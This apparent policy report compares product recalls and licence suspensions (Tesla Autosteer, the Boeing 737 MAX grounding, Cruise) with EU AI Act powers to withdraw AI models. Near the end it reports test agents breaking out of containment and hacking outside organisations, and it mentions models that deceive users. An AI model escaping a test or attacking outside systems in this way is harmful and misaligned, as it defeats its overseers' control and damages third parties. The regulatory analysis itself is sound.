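A recall works only if owners hear about it and act on it. The CPSC measures this with the correction rate, the share of recalled units refunded, replaced or repaired. *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report* (Williams, 2018) gives an overall correction rate of 65% for 865 closed defect cases from fiscal years 2014 to 2016.

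That figure is a misleading guide to what happens in homes, because it includes stock held by manufacturers, distributors and shops, which is much easier to retrieve. Suppose a company recalls 1,000 heaters, of which 600 are in warehouses and 400 are in homes. If it gets back all 600 from the warehouses and 50 from homes, the correction rate is 65%, although seven in eight owners still have a dangerous heater.

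Studies that look only at consumers find much lower rates. Kids In Danger (2024), a child-safety non-profit, obtained companies' recall plans through freedom-of-information requests and found that only 22% of recalled children's products in consumers' hands had been successfully recalled. According to WHIO-TV, the figure covers products recalled in 2022 and counts those that owners had returned, repaired or destroyed. CPSC's *Staff Report to Congress CPSIA Section 104(e)*, on durable infant and toddler products, found that about 25% of the consumers believed to be using a recalled product had contacted the company about it, though not everyone who makes contact then gets the product fixed. Participants at a 2018 workshop held by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, heard that response rates were low in most jurisdictions.

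These figures probably understate the effect of some recalls. A parent who hears about a dangerous toy from a fast-food meal may throw it away, which removes the danger but doesn't count towards the correction rate. The data are also incomplete. Companies are supposed to send the CPSC monthly progress reports, but GAO found that a quarter of them had sent them in less than half of the required months.

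The CPSC also checks recalls itself, for example by visiting shops to see whether they have removed the product from their shelves. GAO found little connection between the number of checks and how dangerous the product was. Staff made 15 checks on a recall of 217,633 units with 115 reported injuries, but 20 on a recall of a less hazardous product with 1,807 units and two injuries.

Williams found that recalls work best when the company contacts buyers directly. Companies that sell through shops often don't know who their buyers are, so workshop participants suggested making it easier to register a product, for instance at the checkout.

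### The EU's General Product Safety Regulation

The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since 13 December 2024, is meant to raise response rates to recalls. A company recalling a product must directly contact every affected customer it can identify. It must not describe the recall as "voluntary" or "precautionary", because such words could make owners think the risk is small. It must normally offer owners a choice between at least two of repair, replacement and refund.

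The regulation covers consumer goods when no more specific EU safety law applies, and national authorities enforce it. They can order a recall themselves, normally after giving the company at least ten working days to respond, or sooner in urgent cases.

Software matters under the regulation mainly because it can make a physical product dangerous. A product's safety assessment must consider cybersecurity and any functions that let the product learn or change, where these are relevant. A company that substantially modifies a product, including by digital means, takes on the manufacturer's legal duties for the modified part, or for the whole product if the change affects its overall safety. For example, if a firm other than the manufacturer issued an update that removed a connected heater's temperature limit, that firm could be held responsible for the result.

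It is less clear how far the regulation covers software sold without hardware. It defines a product as an "item" without mentioning software, whereas the EU's 2024 directive on compensation for defective products explicitly includes software. The AI Act, which deals specifically with AI, has its own recall power and treats the General Product Safety Regulation as a safety net for products whose AI is not high-risk. *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024) explains that the Act follows the EU's usual approach to product safety, in which the law sets broad requirements and technical standards supply the detail.

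Online marketplaces have separate duties, because the seller of a dangerous product may be a small firm outside the EU that ignores the authorities. A marketplace must take down a listing for a dangerous product within two working days of an authority's order. It must also notify customers who bought a recalled product through its site, which is sensible because it has their names and addresses.

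In July 2021, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission brought a case against Amazon over more than 400,000 products that other companies had sold on its site and Amazon had stored and shipped. It took the commission until July 2024 to rule that Amazon was legally responsible for recalling them, and in March 2025 Amazon sued to overturn the order.

### Tesla's Autosteer recall

Car recalls in the United States, overseen by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), work in much the same way. The agency can order a recall after an investigation, but manufacturers usually agree to one first. Owners may normally keep driving a recalled car. Until recently, almost every recall required them to take the car to a garage, but manufacturers can now repair software faults over the internet.

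The largest test of this method so far involved Autosteer, the Tesla feature that keeps a car in its lane. Autosteer and cruise control that adjusts to traffic together make up Tesla's Autopilot. The driver must watch the road throughout and be ready to take over. In August 2021 NHTSA began investigating 11 incidents involving Teslas using Autosteer and stationary emergency vehicles.

NHTSA's *EA22002 Close Resume* (2024) reports that the agency eventually analysed 956 crashes. It set aside 489 for reasons such as Autopilot not being in use, the other driver being at fault or there being too little data. In 211 of the remaining 467, a Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle although an attentive driver would have had time to react. Foreseeable misuse by the driver apparently played a part in at least 13 fatal crashes. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot encouraged drivers to trust it but did too little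 to keep them paying attention.

Tesla did not accept this analysis, but after seven weeks of meetings with the agency it agreed on 5 December 2023 to a recall "in the interest of resolving" the investigation, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023). The recall covered 2,031,220 vehicles, nearly every Tesla with Autosteer built for the American market since 2012. Tesla began sending the update on or shortly after 12 December. The recall took no cars off the road, and Autosteer stayed available.

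The update made the warnings more prominent on some models. It also made the checks on drivers stricter, especially just after they switched Autopilot on and when they approached traffic lights or stop signs away from highways. If a driver repeatedly ignored the warnings, the update blocked Autopilot for a week. This block amounts to a small ban on use that applies only to the careless driver.

Tesla had updated 1,821,966 vehicles, or about 90%, by its first quarterly report on 1 May 2024. By January 2026 the total was 2,007,492, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). A later recall of Teslas whose software might not detect an unlatched bonnet had reached 99.3% by July 2026, based on the figures in NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V554* (2026). No recall of millions of products comes close to these completion rates if it depends on owners posting back a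 form or driving to a garage.

A high completion rate shows only that the cars have the new software, not that it works. On 25 April 2024, the day it closed the original investigation, NHTSA opened another into whether the fix was adequate. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla dated 6 May, lists several concerns:

- Updated cars had already been in 20 crashes of the kinds that led to the recall.
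- With the cabin camera covered, NHTSA's testers could find no difference in when the warnings to the driver began before and after the update.
- One part of the fix, a simpler way of switching Autopilot on, was off by default in cars already sold, and drivers could turn it on and off even while driving.
- Tesla had since altered the sensitivity of the stricter checks that followed activation.

A fix that prevented most crashes would still leave some, so the 20 crashes do not prove that this one failed. NHTSA asked Tesla for the miles driven on Autopilot with and without the update, which it would need to compare crash rates. The camera test is better evidence of a weakness, though only in one part of the fix. Phil Koopman, a specialist in automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had tried to do as little as possible. The inquiry moved slowly, and in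 August 2024 NHTSA (2024) gave Tesla more time to answer one of its questions.

It took 28 months to get from the first investigation to the recall, so the fast update did little to shorten the total time that drivers were at risk. Some investigations end without a recall. NHTSA investigated sudden braking in 695,000 Teslas for more than four years before closing the case in July 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

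Neither a fine nor a revoked licence would have been much use against Autosteer. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, so Tesla had no federal approval for NHTSA to revoke. Even a large fine would not have changed the software. A manufacturer can owe a civil penalty if it reports a defect more than five working days after deciding that one exists, but Tesla filed its report within that limit.

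NHTSA might instead have pressed Tesla to switch Autosteer off until tests showed that the fix worked. Tesla had the technical means to do this, since its update could block the feature for individual drivers. Switching it off would have prevented further crashes caused by misuse of Autosteer, but about two million owners would have lost a feature they had paid for and that Tesla said made driving safer. A regulator facing a dangerous AI model could likewise either let people keep using the model while it is fixed or suspend it until someone has tested the fix.

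### What a remote fix depends on

A remote update avoids the main weakness of ordinary recalls, which is that most owners do nothing. It also makes narrow remedies practical, because the maker can change one function and leave the rest of the product alone. Peloton used the same method on a smaller scale when it added a passcode lock by software update for owners who kept their Tread+. An update also costs little compared with refunding 125,000 treadmills, so a maker is less likely to contest one.

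Because remote fixes cost so little, a maker can satisfy a regulator with a weak one and strengthen it only if someone complains. The regulator then depends heavily on the company it is regulating. Tesla wrote the update, distributed it, reported how many cars had received it and later changed part of it. A maker can also weaken a software repair overnight without the owner noticing, whereas a mechanical repair usually stays as the garage left it. A regulator that accepts a remote fix would therefore need to do its own tests of the updated product and require notice of later changes.

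A remote fix also works only if the maker still exists, can reach the product and controls its software. A car that never connects to the internet gets no update, and 23,728 of the recalled Teslas still lacked the fix after two years. If the maker goes bankrupt and switches off its servers, nobody may be able to send an update.

A developer that hosts its own AI model meets these conditions even more fully than Tesla does, because it doesn't have to wait for two million cars to download an update. But Perez warns that stopping an AI agent at one point may leave its activity running elsewhere. A developer that has published its model's weights cannot update other people's copies and usually has no list of who holds them, so it is in a worse position to carry out a recall than a treadmill maker that has its customers' registration cards.

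## Suspended permissions: the Boeing 737 MAX and Cruise's driverless taxis

Tesla owners could keep driving during the Autosteer recall. Airliners and driverless taxis, however, need official permission to operate, so regulators can keep them out of service until the company has fixed the fault. Boeing and Cruise, General Motors' driverless-taxi company, each faced such a suspension and later a fine over the same events, which allows a direct comparison of the two sanctions.

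### Grounding the 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. The aircraft's MCAS software pushed the nose down when a single sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. A false reading from that sensor could make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by having airlines add emergency instructions to the flight manual, and the aircraft kept flying. In an analysis that December, the FAA estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime unless Boeing fixed the software. Boeing was still working on the fix on 10 March 2019, when an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off and killed 157 people.

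China grounded the model the next day and the European Union the day after. More than 40 countries had acted before the United States did, according to MIT Technology Review's *An emergency order has now grounded Boeing 737 Max jets in the US*. Engineers in the FAA office overseeing Boeing had recommended grounding the plane sooner because the two crashes looked similar, according to Greg Wallace of CNN, writing about a later inspector general's report. Other data suggested that the crashes were unrelated, and senior officials decided to wait for more data. David Shepardson of Reuters reports that an engineer estimated the risk at more than 13 times the agency's guideline in a draft analysis of 12 March.

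The FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, said the agency had no basis for a grounding. A day later President Trump called for one and the FAA ordered it, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019). Elwell cited new evidence from the wreckage, but the FAA was also under heavy pressure from abroad and from the White House, so it is hard to tell how much the evidence influenced the decision.

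The FAA's order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), cited wreckage and improved satellite tracking that indicated "some similarities" between the crashes, enough to justify investigating whether they had a shared cause. The FAA could ground the planes without proving that MCAS was responsible or that Boeing had broken any rule. Federal law lets the agency's head issue orders that take effect immediately in an emergency. Anyone with a substantial interest then had 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the order, but Boeing supported the grounding.

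The order applied to airlines and other operators. US airlines could not fly the 737 MAX anywhere, and nobody could fly it in the United States. Aircraft already in the air could finish their journeys, and the FAA could permit flights without passengers for storage, repairs or testing. An airline that disobeyed risked losing its operating certificate, so the threat of licence revocation helped enforce the ban. Boeing kept building the aircraft for months but had to store them.

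### Conditions for return to service

The grounding order had no end date. The FAA lifted it on 18 November 2020, 20 months later, and on the same day published what airlines had to do to each aircraft before it carried passengers again. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) required:

- new flight-control software, under which MCAS uses both sensors, shuts down for the rest of the flight if they disagree significantly, and activates only once each time the angle becomes too steep;
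- a cockpit alert when the sensors disagree;
- new wiring routes and revised emergency procedures;
- a test of the sensors and a test flight.

The new software also limits how far MCAS can move the tail, so pilots can always control the aircraft's pitch with the control column alone.

The FAA and regulators from Brazil, Canada and the European Union jointly tested the new procedures and concluded that airline pilots needed simulator training. A separate panel reviewed the redesign. It included experts from NASA and the US Air Force, and FAA specialists who had not worked on the original approval. The FAA also answered about 230 public submissions. Several commenters argued that Boeing should remove MCAS, and the families of the Ethiopian Airlines victims objected to its basic design. The agency replied that the redesigned aircraft met its safety standards whether or not MCAS was working.

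Even then, airlines could not resume flights immediately. The FAA still had to approve each US airline's training programme, and it planned to inspect each newly built 737 MAX (FAA, 2021).

Perez points out that the 737 MAX's return to service did not depend on completing the accident investigations. The FAA did the same in 2013, when it grounded the Boeing 787 after two battery incidents and let it fly again once operators had modified the battery system by an approved method. A regulator can therefore end a suspension when it has good evidence that a fix works, even if investigators have not yet agreed on everything that contributed to the accident.

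### What the grounding and the fine cost Boeing

In January 2020 Boeing put the cost of the grounding at $18.6 billion, according to CBS News' *Boeing posts first annual loss since 1997 as 737 Max costs rise*. FlightGlobal reports that this included $8.3 billion in compensation and other concessions to customers and $6.3 billion in higher production costs. Boeing (2020) expected to spend the remaining $4 billion or so on halting production and slowly restarting it. The grounding lasted another ten months, so the final cost may have been higher.

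A year later Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the United States. It admitted that two employees had misled the FAA about MCAS. Most of the money was compensation, including $1.77 billion that Boeing had already set aside for airlines and $500 million for the victims' families. The criminal penalty was $243.6 million, and Boeing's estimate of the grounding's cost was 76 times that amount.

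According to Air Freight News, Boeing's penalty equalled the amount it had saved by avoiding full simulator training for pilots. A fine of that size does no more than cancel the saving, and does that only if the company is certain to be caught.

The cost of the grounding brought Boeing's total potential loss to about $18.8 billion. If it stood to save $243.6 million, a 1.3% chance of that loss should have been enough to deter it. The real gain was probably larger than the saving on training, because avoiding simulator sessions helped Boeing sell the aircraft against Airbus's A320. But the most likely reason the risk didn't deter Boeing is that the people involved never expected the aircraft to crash, and even a very expensive ban can fail to deter a company that doesn't expect it.

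The cost of a grounding also depends little on blame. If Boeing had told the FAA everything and made an honest design mistake, the grounding would have cost it about as much. Only the criminal case dealt with the deception, and it moved slowly. The Justice Department's *United States v. The Boeing Company* records that in May 2024 the department found Boeing in breach of the 2021 agreement for failing to set up an adequate programme to prevent fraud. A judge rejected a proposed guilty plea that December. In May 2025 the two sides agreed to end the prosecution, with a total penalty that Boeing put at $487.2 million, half of which it had paid in 2021.

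Judge Reed O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025. He said he had no authority to refuse, although in his view the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" (Insurance Journal, 2026). Some of the victims' families appealed, and the Fifth Circuit ruled against them on 31 March 2026 (*In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*, 2026). The criminal case was therefore still in court seven years after the second crash, whereas the FAA had grounded the aircraft three days after it.

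### Cruise

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit the pedestrian and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging the victim about 20 feet (Silicon Republic, *California suspends Cruise’s robotaxi permit over safety risks*, 2023).

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, said that the video Cruise first showed it ended before the dragging. Cruise replied that it had shared the material promptly, according to *Cruise shuts down self driving cars due to California safety concerns*. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate later reported that employees had tried to play the full video, but a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing all of it, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging.

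The DMV had already tried a milder measure in August, when it had Cruise halve its San Francisco fleet after one of the company's cars collided with a fire engine, according to NACS's *Cruise Self-Driving Cars Suspended in San Francisco* (2023). On 24 October, 22 days after the pedestrian's injury, it suspended Cruise's permits to carry the public and to test cars without a driver. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) says the department did so because the cars were not safe for public use and the company had misrepresented safety information. The suspension took effect at once and had no fixed length. The DMV gave Cruise a list of steps towards reinstatement and would judge whether the company had completed them.

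Cruise had five days to appeal but instead stopped its driverless service across the country. It could still test cars in California with a safety driver. Passengers in San Francisco could still take driverless taxis run by Cruise's rival Waymo, which had its own permits.

The fines came much later and were small by comparison. In June 2024 the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates taxi services, approved a penalty of $112,500. NHTSA followed in September with a $1.5 million penalty, and in November Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. All three penalties, about $2.1 million in total, were for withholding information about the crash or reporting it falsely. By then, General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise.

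General Motors announced on 10 December 2024 that it would stop funding driverless taxis, citing the time and money needed to expand the business and growing competition. California had still not restored Cruise's driverless permits. The suspension was probably not the only cause, since Cruise was losing well over $1 billion a year before the accident, but it kept Cruise off the streets of its most important market for more than a year while Waymo expanded.

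### Tesla's licences in California

California threatened Tesla with suspension for a different kind of breach, misleading advertising. From May 2021 Tesla marketed driver-assistance features as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", although the cars could not drive themselves. In November 2023 the DMV filed accusations against the two licences that let Tesla make and sell cars in the state.

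The Tesla case took much longer than Cruise's. Transport Topics' *California Set to Suspend Tesla Sales Over Autopilot* explains that the DMV often needs an administrative law judge's approval to discipline a licence holder. A judge heard the case in July 2025 and in November proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The DMV accepted the findings but softened the penalty. According to California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), it permanently put the manufacturing suspension on hold and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with its use of "Autopilot". If Tesla failed to do so, it would lose its dealer licence for 30 days in California, which Insurance Journal's *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (2025) calls its biggest US market.

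Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". In February 2026 the DMV announced that the company had also stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would avoid any suspension (California DMV, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026).

This gives some support to Braithwaite's view that severe penalties can work without being used. However, Tesla only had to change its wording, and it kept whatever it had earned from the misleading name over nearly five years. The judge had found that Tesla intentionally used ambiguity to mislead consumers, according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026). The conditional suspension ended the practice but did not penalise Tesla for it, whereas a fine could have recovered some of the gain.

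### Which of these conditions AI developers share

The FAA and the DMV could act against Boeing's aircraft and Cruise's taxis within days or weeks because the airlines and Cruise depended on their permits, and because the regulators knew which vehicles to stop, knew which company was responsible for each one, and could tell the companies what to do to get back into service.

American AI developers don't need a permit to release a model, and Perez notes that a June 2026 executive order on advanced AI expressly declines to authorise mandatory licensing. Without a permit to suspend, a regulator has less to threaten a developer with if the developer ignores an order. China's filing requirements for public AI services come closer to a permit.

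Like Cruise, developers of hosted models both design and operate their product, unlike developers of open-weight models. If cloud companies also sell access to the model, the order has to cover them too, as the FAA's order covered every airline.

Perez also found that in about 80% of 1,213 recorded incidents, nobody stopped the AI system that was causing harm. Where a stop had been possible, informational, economic and societal harms mostly lacked a legal authority or suitable institution to order it, which a permit system could supply, while physical harms and harms by AI agents, which take actions on a user's behalf, mostly lacked the technical means. Two language models classified the incidents, so the figures are best treated as rough, but they suggest that a power to suspend permits would help less with agents than with chatbots.

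Writing the conditions for return may be the hardest part. Perez finds no counterpart in AI governance to aviation's sequence of halting, fixing, checking and returning to service. The FAA knew that a single faulty sensor could trigger MCAS, and it could apply an established standard that no single failure may prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely. An AI regulator could do something similar if users had found a particular way round a model's safeguards, since it could test whether the developer had blocked it. It would struggle if a model occasionally deceived its users for reasons nobody understood. The developer might train the behaviour away in every known test without anyone knowing whether it would return in other situations.

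The length of a suspension also matters more for AI. Airlines still wanted the 737 MAX after 20 months because they use an aircraft for decades. A frontier model suspended for that long would be obsolete when it returned, so a long suspension would in practice be a permanent ban.

### The effect on a firm's safe products

Boeing illustrates the objection that revoking a firm's licence also stops its safe products. The company's defence and services divisions brought in about $45 billion in 2019, and it kept delivering other airliners during the grounding. If the government had shut down the whole company, airlines would also have lost its support for thousands of older Boeing aircraft, which might have made flying more dangerous.

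WUSF (2021) reported that a criminal conviction would bar Boeing from future government contracts, but Fortune's *Boeing pleads guilty to fraud in fatal 737 Max crashes* (2024) says that agencies have some freedom to hire a convicted company.

A regulator can suspend permission for one product or activity. The FAA grounded only the 737 MAX, and the California DMV let Cruise keep its permit for testing with safety drivers. Suspending Tesla's dealer licence, by contrast, would have stopped the sale of every new Tesla in California over the name of one feature. A legislature that licenses AI would therefore do better to license each model than each developer.

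Dishonesty may still justify action against the whole firm. The FAA had reason to doubt what Boeing said about its other aircraft after learning that Boeing employees had misled the agency about MCAS. Likewise, if an AI developer hid a dangerous test result for its newest model, its results for older models would be suspect. The regulator could leave those models online while independent testers checked them, and suspend only the ones that failed or that the developer refused to submit. Revoking the firm's licence would make more sense if the developer kept lying.

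Limiting a ban to one product softens the penalty only for firms that have other products to sell. Boeing could borrow money and keep delivering 787s while the 737 MAX was grounded, but Cruise's business was driverless taxis. An AI start-up with a single model would be in a similar position to Cruise.

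## The EU AI Act and other AI laws that let an authority stop a model

Like the United States, the European Union does not license AI developers, but its AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets authorities take AI off the market roughly as they would an unsafe consumer product. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, supervises general-purpose AI models through its AI Office. These models can do many different tasks, and other companies build them into their products. National authorities supervise most AI systems, meaning finished products such as a program that screens job applicants.

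### The Commission's powers over general-purpose models

Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes escalating powers to demand documents, evaluate the model, and require measures against it. If a developer's documents leave the Commission in doubt, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure for these evaluations, lets the Commission ask for the source code, the weights, the servers that host the model and every level of access that the developer's own staff have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would record what the evaluators did. CCIA Europe (2026), a technology trade association, asked for stronger protection of models' security in its comments on the draft. The concern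 is reasonable, since an evaluator could leak the weights. The final rules require outside experts to maintain security protocols throughout their appointment.

Before requiring measures, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk (the Act's term for large-scale harms from the most advanced models), the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. The Commission thus gets an enforceable commitment without having to prove a breach.

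Otherwise, the Commission can turn to the power in the European Commission's *Article 93*. Where "necessary and appropriate", it may request that a developer:

- comply with its basic duties, such as keeping documentation;
- reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern";
- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

Under Article 93, only the request to reduce a risk depends on an evaluation. On a literal reading, the Commission therefore needs an evaluation to require an extra safeguard, but not to require the withdrawal of the whole model. In practice, it would probably need strong evidence to defend a withdrawal in court. Article 93 also sets no maximum length for a withdrawal and no conditions for the model's return, so the Commission and the developer would have to work these out, perhaps through binding commitments.

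### What makes a "request" binding

Despite its name, the request is binding, because a separate provision, the European Commission's *Article 101*, lets the Commission fine a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to comply. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover (total sales) in the previous financial year, whichever is higher.

The same maximum fine applies to breaking the Act's rules on models, withholding information and refusing access for an evaluation. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% for information and access failures, but the official text does not include it. A developer that withholds evidence from the Commission to avoid a possible withdrawal therefore risks as large a fine as one that breaks the rules on models.

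A request to withdraw a model is in effect a deployment ban, but the only penalty the Act provides for ignoring it is a fine. The Commission cannot switch the model off itself. It is also unclear whether the Commission could keep penalising a developer for as long as it refused. Article 101's rules for setting the amount mention "periodic penalty payments", which normally build up until a company obeys, but the article lists only fines among the penalties the Commission may impose.

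In an emergency, the Commission has a more forceful option, which is also the EU's clearest power to block a model's release. The implementing regulation took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. It allows the Commission to order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, when there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence appears to show one before the case has been fully argued.

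This power is narrower than the one the FAA used against the 737 MAX because it requires an apparent infringement. It would not cover a developer that followed every rule and still produced a dangerous model, though Article 93 might.

The emergency power may also be open to challenge. The Commission adopted the regulation under provisions of the Act that let it write detailed procedures for evaluations and fines, and a developer could argue that blocking a model is more than a procedure. Article 101 also does not specifically list disobeying an interim order among the conduct the Commission can fine.

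A fine takes longer. The Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. It has five years from the breach to impose the fine, and each investigative step, such as a request for information, restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years. A developer could therefore be fined long after it retired the model. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes a later draft that has a similar rule, with six such steps.

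### National authorities and AI systems

National authorities follow the procedure in the European Commission's *Article 79* when they have good reason to think an AI system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. Suppose the Spanish authority suspects that an app exploits elderly users in a way the Act prohibits. The authority evaluates the app, and the Act sets no deadline for this evaluation. If the app breaks the rules, the authority must require the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days.

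If the company does nothing, the authority must restrict or ban the app in Spain, or have it withdrawn or recalled, and notify the Commission and the other member states. They have 30 days to object. If nobody does, the ban counts as justified and the other countries must restrict the app too. If somebody objects, the Commission has 60 days from the notification to decide. For breaches that don't involve a prohibited practice, the period for objecting is three months, and the Commission has six months to decide, according to the copy of Article 81 on ai-act-law.eu.

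A national ban can begin about three weeks after the authority finds a breach, but it may take another six months to cover the whole EU. During that time, a company can keep selling the disputed product in the other 26 member states.

Two other procedures apply only to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. The European Commission's *Article 82* covers a system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous. The authority can require the company to remove the danger, even though there is no breach to fine. Perez notes that other countries do not have to take the same measure, because the Commission decides only whether the national measure was justified and may propose others. The European Commission's *Article 83* covers missing paperwork, such as technical documentation or the CE marking that shows a product meets EU rules. If the developer misses the deadline to supply it,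 the authority must restrict, ban, withdraw or recall the system. A developer cannot avoid these rules by labelling its system low-risk, since a national authority can review that classification under Springlex's *Article 80*.

| Power | Who uses it | When it applies | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 93 request | Commission | A measure against a general-purpose model is necessary and appropriate | None in the article |
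| Interim order | Commission | Urgent risk of serious damage, with a prima facie infringement | None in the regulation |
| Article 79 | National authority | A system is dangerous and breaks the Act | At most 15 working days for the company to act |
| Article 82 | National authority | A high-risk system is dangerous but complies | The authority may set one |
| Article 83 | National authority | A high-risk system lacks required paperwork | The authority may set one |

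A recall under the Act can include disabling a system that customers already have, though this is much harder when they hold their own copies of the weights. High-risk systems must also have a stop button or something similar. Perez points out that the Act gives no public authority the power to press it; the people overseeing the system and the organisation using it decide when to do so.

### Which duties apply now

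An authority can enforce only duties that already apply. In July 2026, the EU postponed many of the AI Act's duties through an amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's briefing site, the main rules for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into certain regulated products from 2 August 2028. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the original date for the first group as 2 August 2026. Until the new dates, national authorities will have little use for Articles 82 and 83.

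The duties for general-purpose models kept their original timetable. Models released since 2 August 2025 must comply now, and the Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. Older models have until August 2027. All developers of general-purpose models must keep documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, although some duties are lighter for open-source models. Developers of the most advanced models have further duties, including testing the models, reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and maintaining cybersecurity.

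The Act's prohibitions, such as the one on AI that manipulates people in harmful ways, are also in force. According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the Omnibus added two more prohibitions, which apply from 2 December 2026. They cover systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Chatbots must tell users that they are talking to AI.

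The Omnibus also expanded the AI Office's role. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the office itself enforces the prohibitions and transparency rules when one company makes both the system and the underlying model, or when the system is part of a very large online platform. The AI Office is therefore responsible for both the chatbot and the model when a developer runs a chatbot on its own model. A start-up that builds a chatbot on another company's model generally answers to a national authority.

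### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as "a first tool of choice" for the AI Office. The Office had held these dialogues for a year before it could compel developers to do anything, and it said they would continue and might intensify. It may use its formal powers if dialogue is not enough.

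This can work partly because most large developers have made specific promises. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral, OpenAI and others have signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signatories agree to go ahead with a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable, and otherwise to restrict it, withdraw it or add safeguards. These commitments give the AI Office something definite to question, but each developer decides what is acceptable, so there is no guarantee that it will stop when the office thinks it should. Meta has not signed, and Christoph notes that companies outside the code can expect more requests for information.

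The new powers came just after two serious incidents. According to Perez, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in an internal test broke out onto the open internet in July 2026, and 700 of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the attack without knowing where it came from. Anthropic then disclosed that some of its models had hacked into three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was in talks with both developers on 31 July.

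On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models. Mätzler, who has represented such developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that he had found the office very cooperative before August, but took the requests as a sign that it now expected companies to be ready. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their additional duties.

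*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that by 14 October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacking. It also raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. Withdrawal under Article 93 would have been a poor remedy for such an escape because it takes a model off the EU market, whereas OpenAI's agents did their damage during an internal test. A developer could comply with a withdrawal request and continue to run the same test elsewhere. A request for better containment would address the problem more directly, if the Act's duties apply to models during internal testing.

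No fine or Article 93 withdrawal had become public by early December 2026, but four months is too short to conclude much. Christoph compares the AI Office's enforcement with the Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Under that law, the Commission opened a case against X within months but imposed no fines in the first year.

The AI Office also has few staff. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* put the responsible unit at 36 people, and Fortune (2026) reported that the office was adding 38. Christoph cites a recommendation by the group Pour Demain that at least 160 staff supervise general-purpose models by 2030. This is a particular problem for bans, because the Commission must say what is wrong with the model and later judge whether the developer has fixed it. A fine for failing to hand over a document requires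 much less technical work.

The EU also faces political pressure. After it fined Google $1 billion under its digital competition rules in July, President Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models*. Withdrawing a leading American model would probably provoke at least as strong a reaction.

### A 3% fine compared with a withdrawal

A hypothetical developer has worldwide turnover of €20 billion a year, including €4 billion from selling one model in the EU. The largest fine under Article 101 would be 3% of that turnover, or €600 million. If the Commission had the model withdrawn, the developer would lose about €333 million of sales each month (€4 billion ÷ 12), so its lost sales would equal the maximum fine after about 1.8 months.

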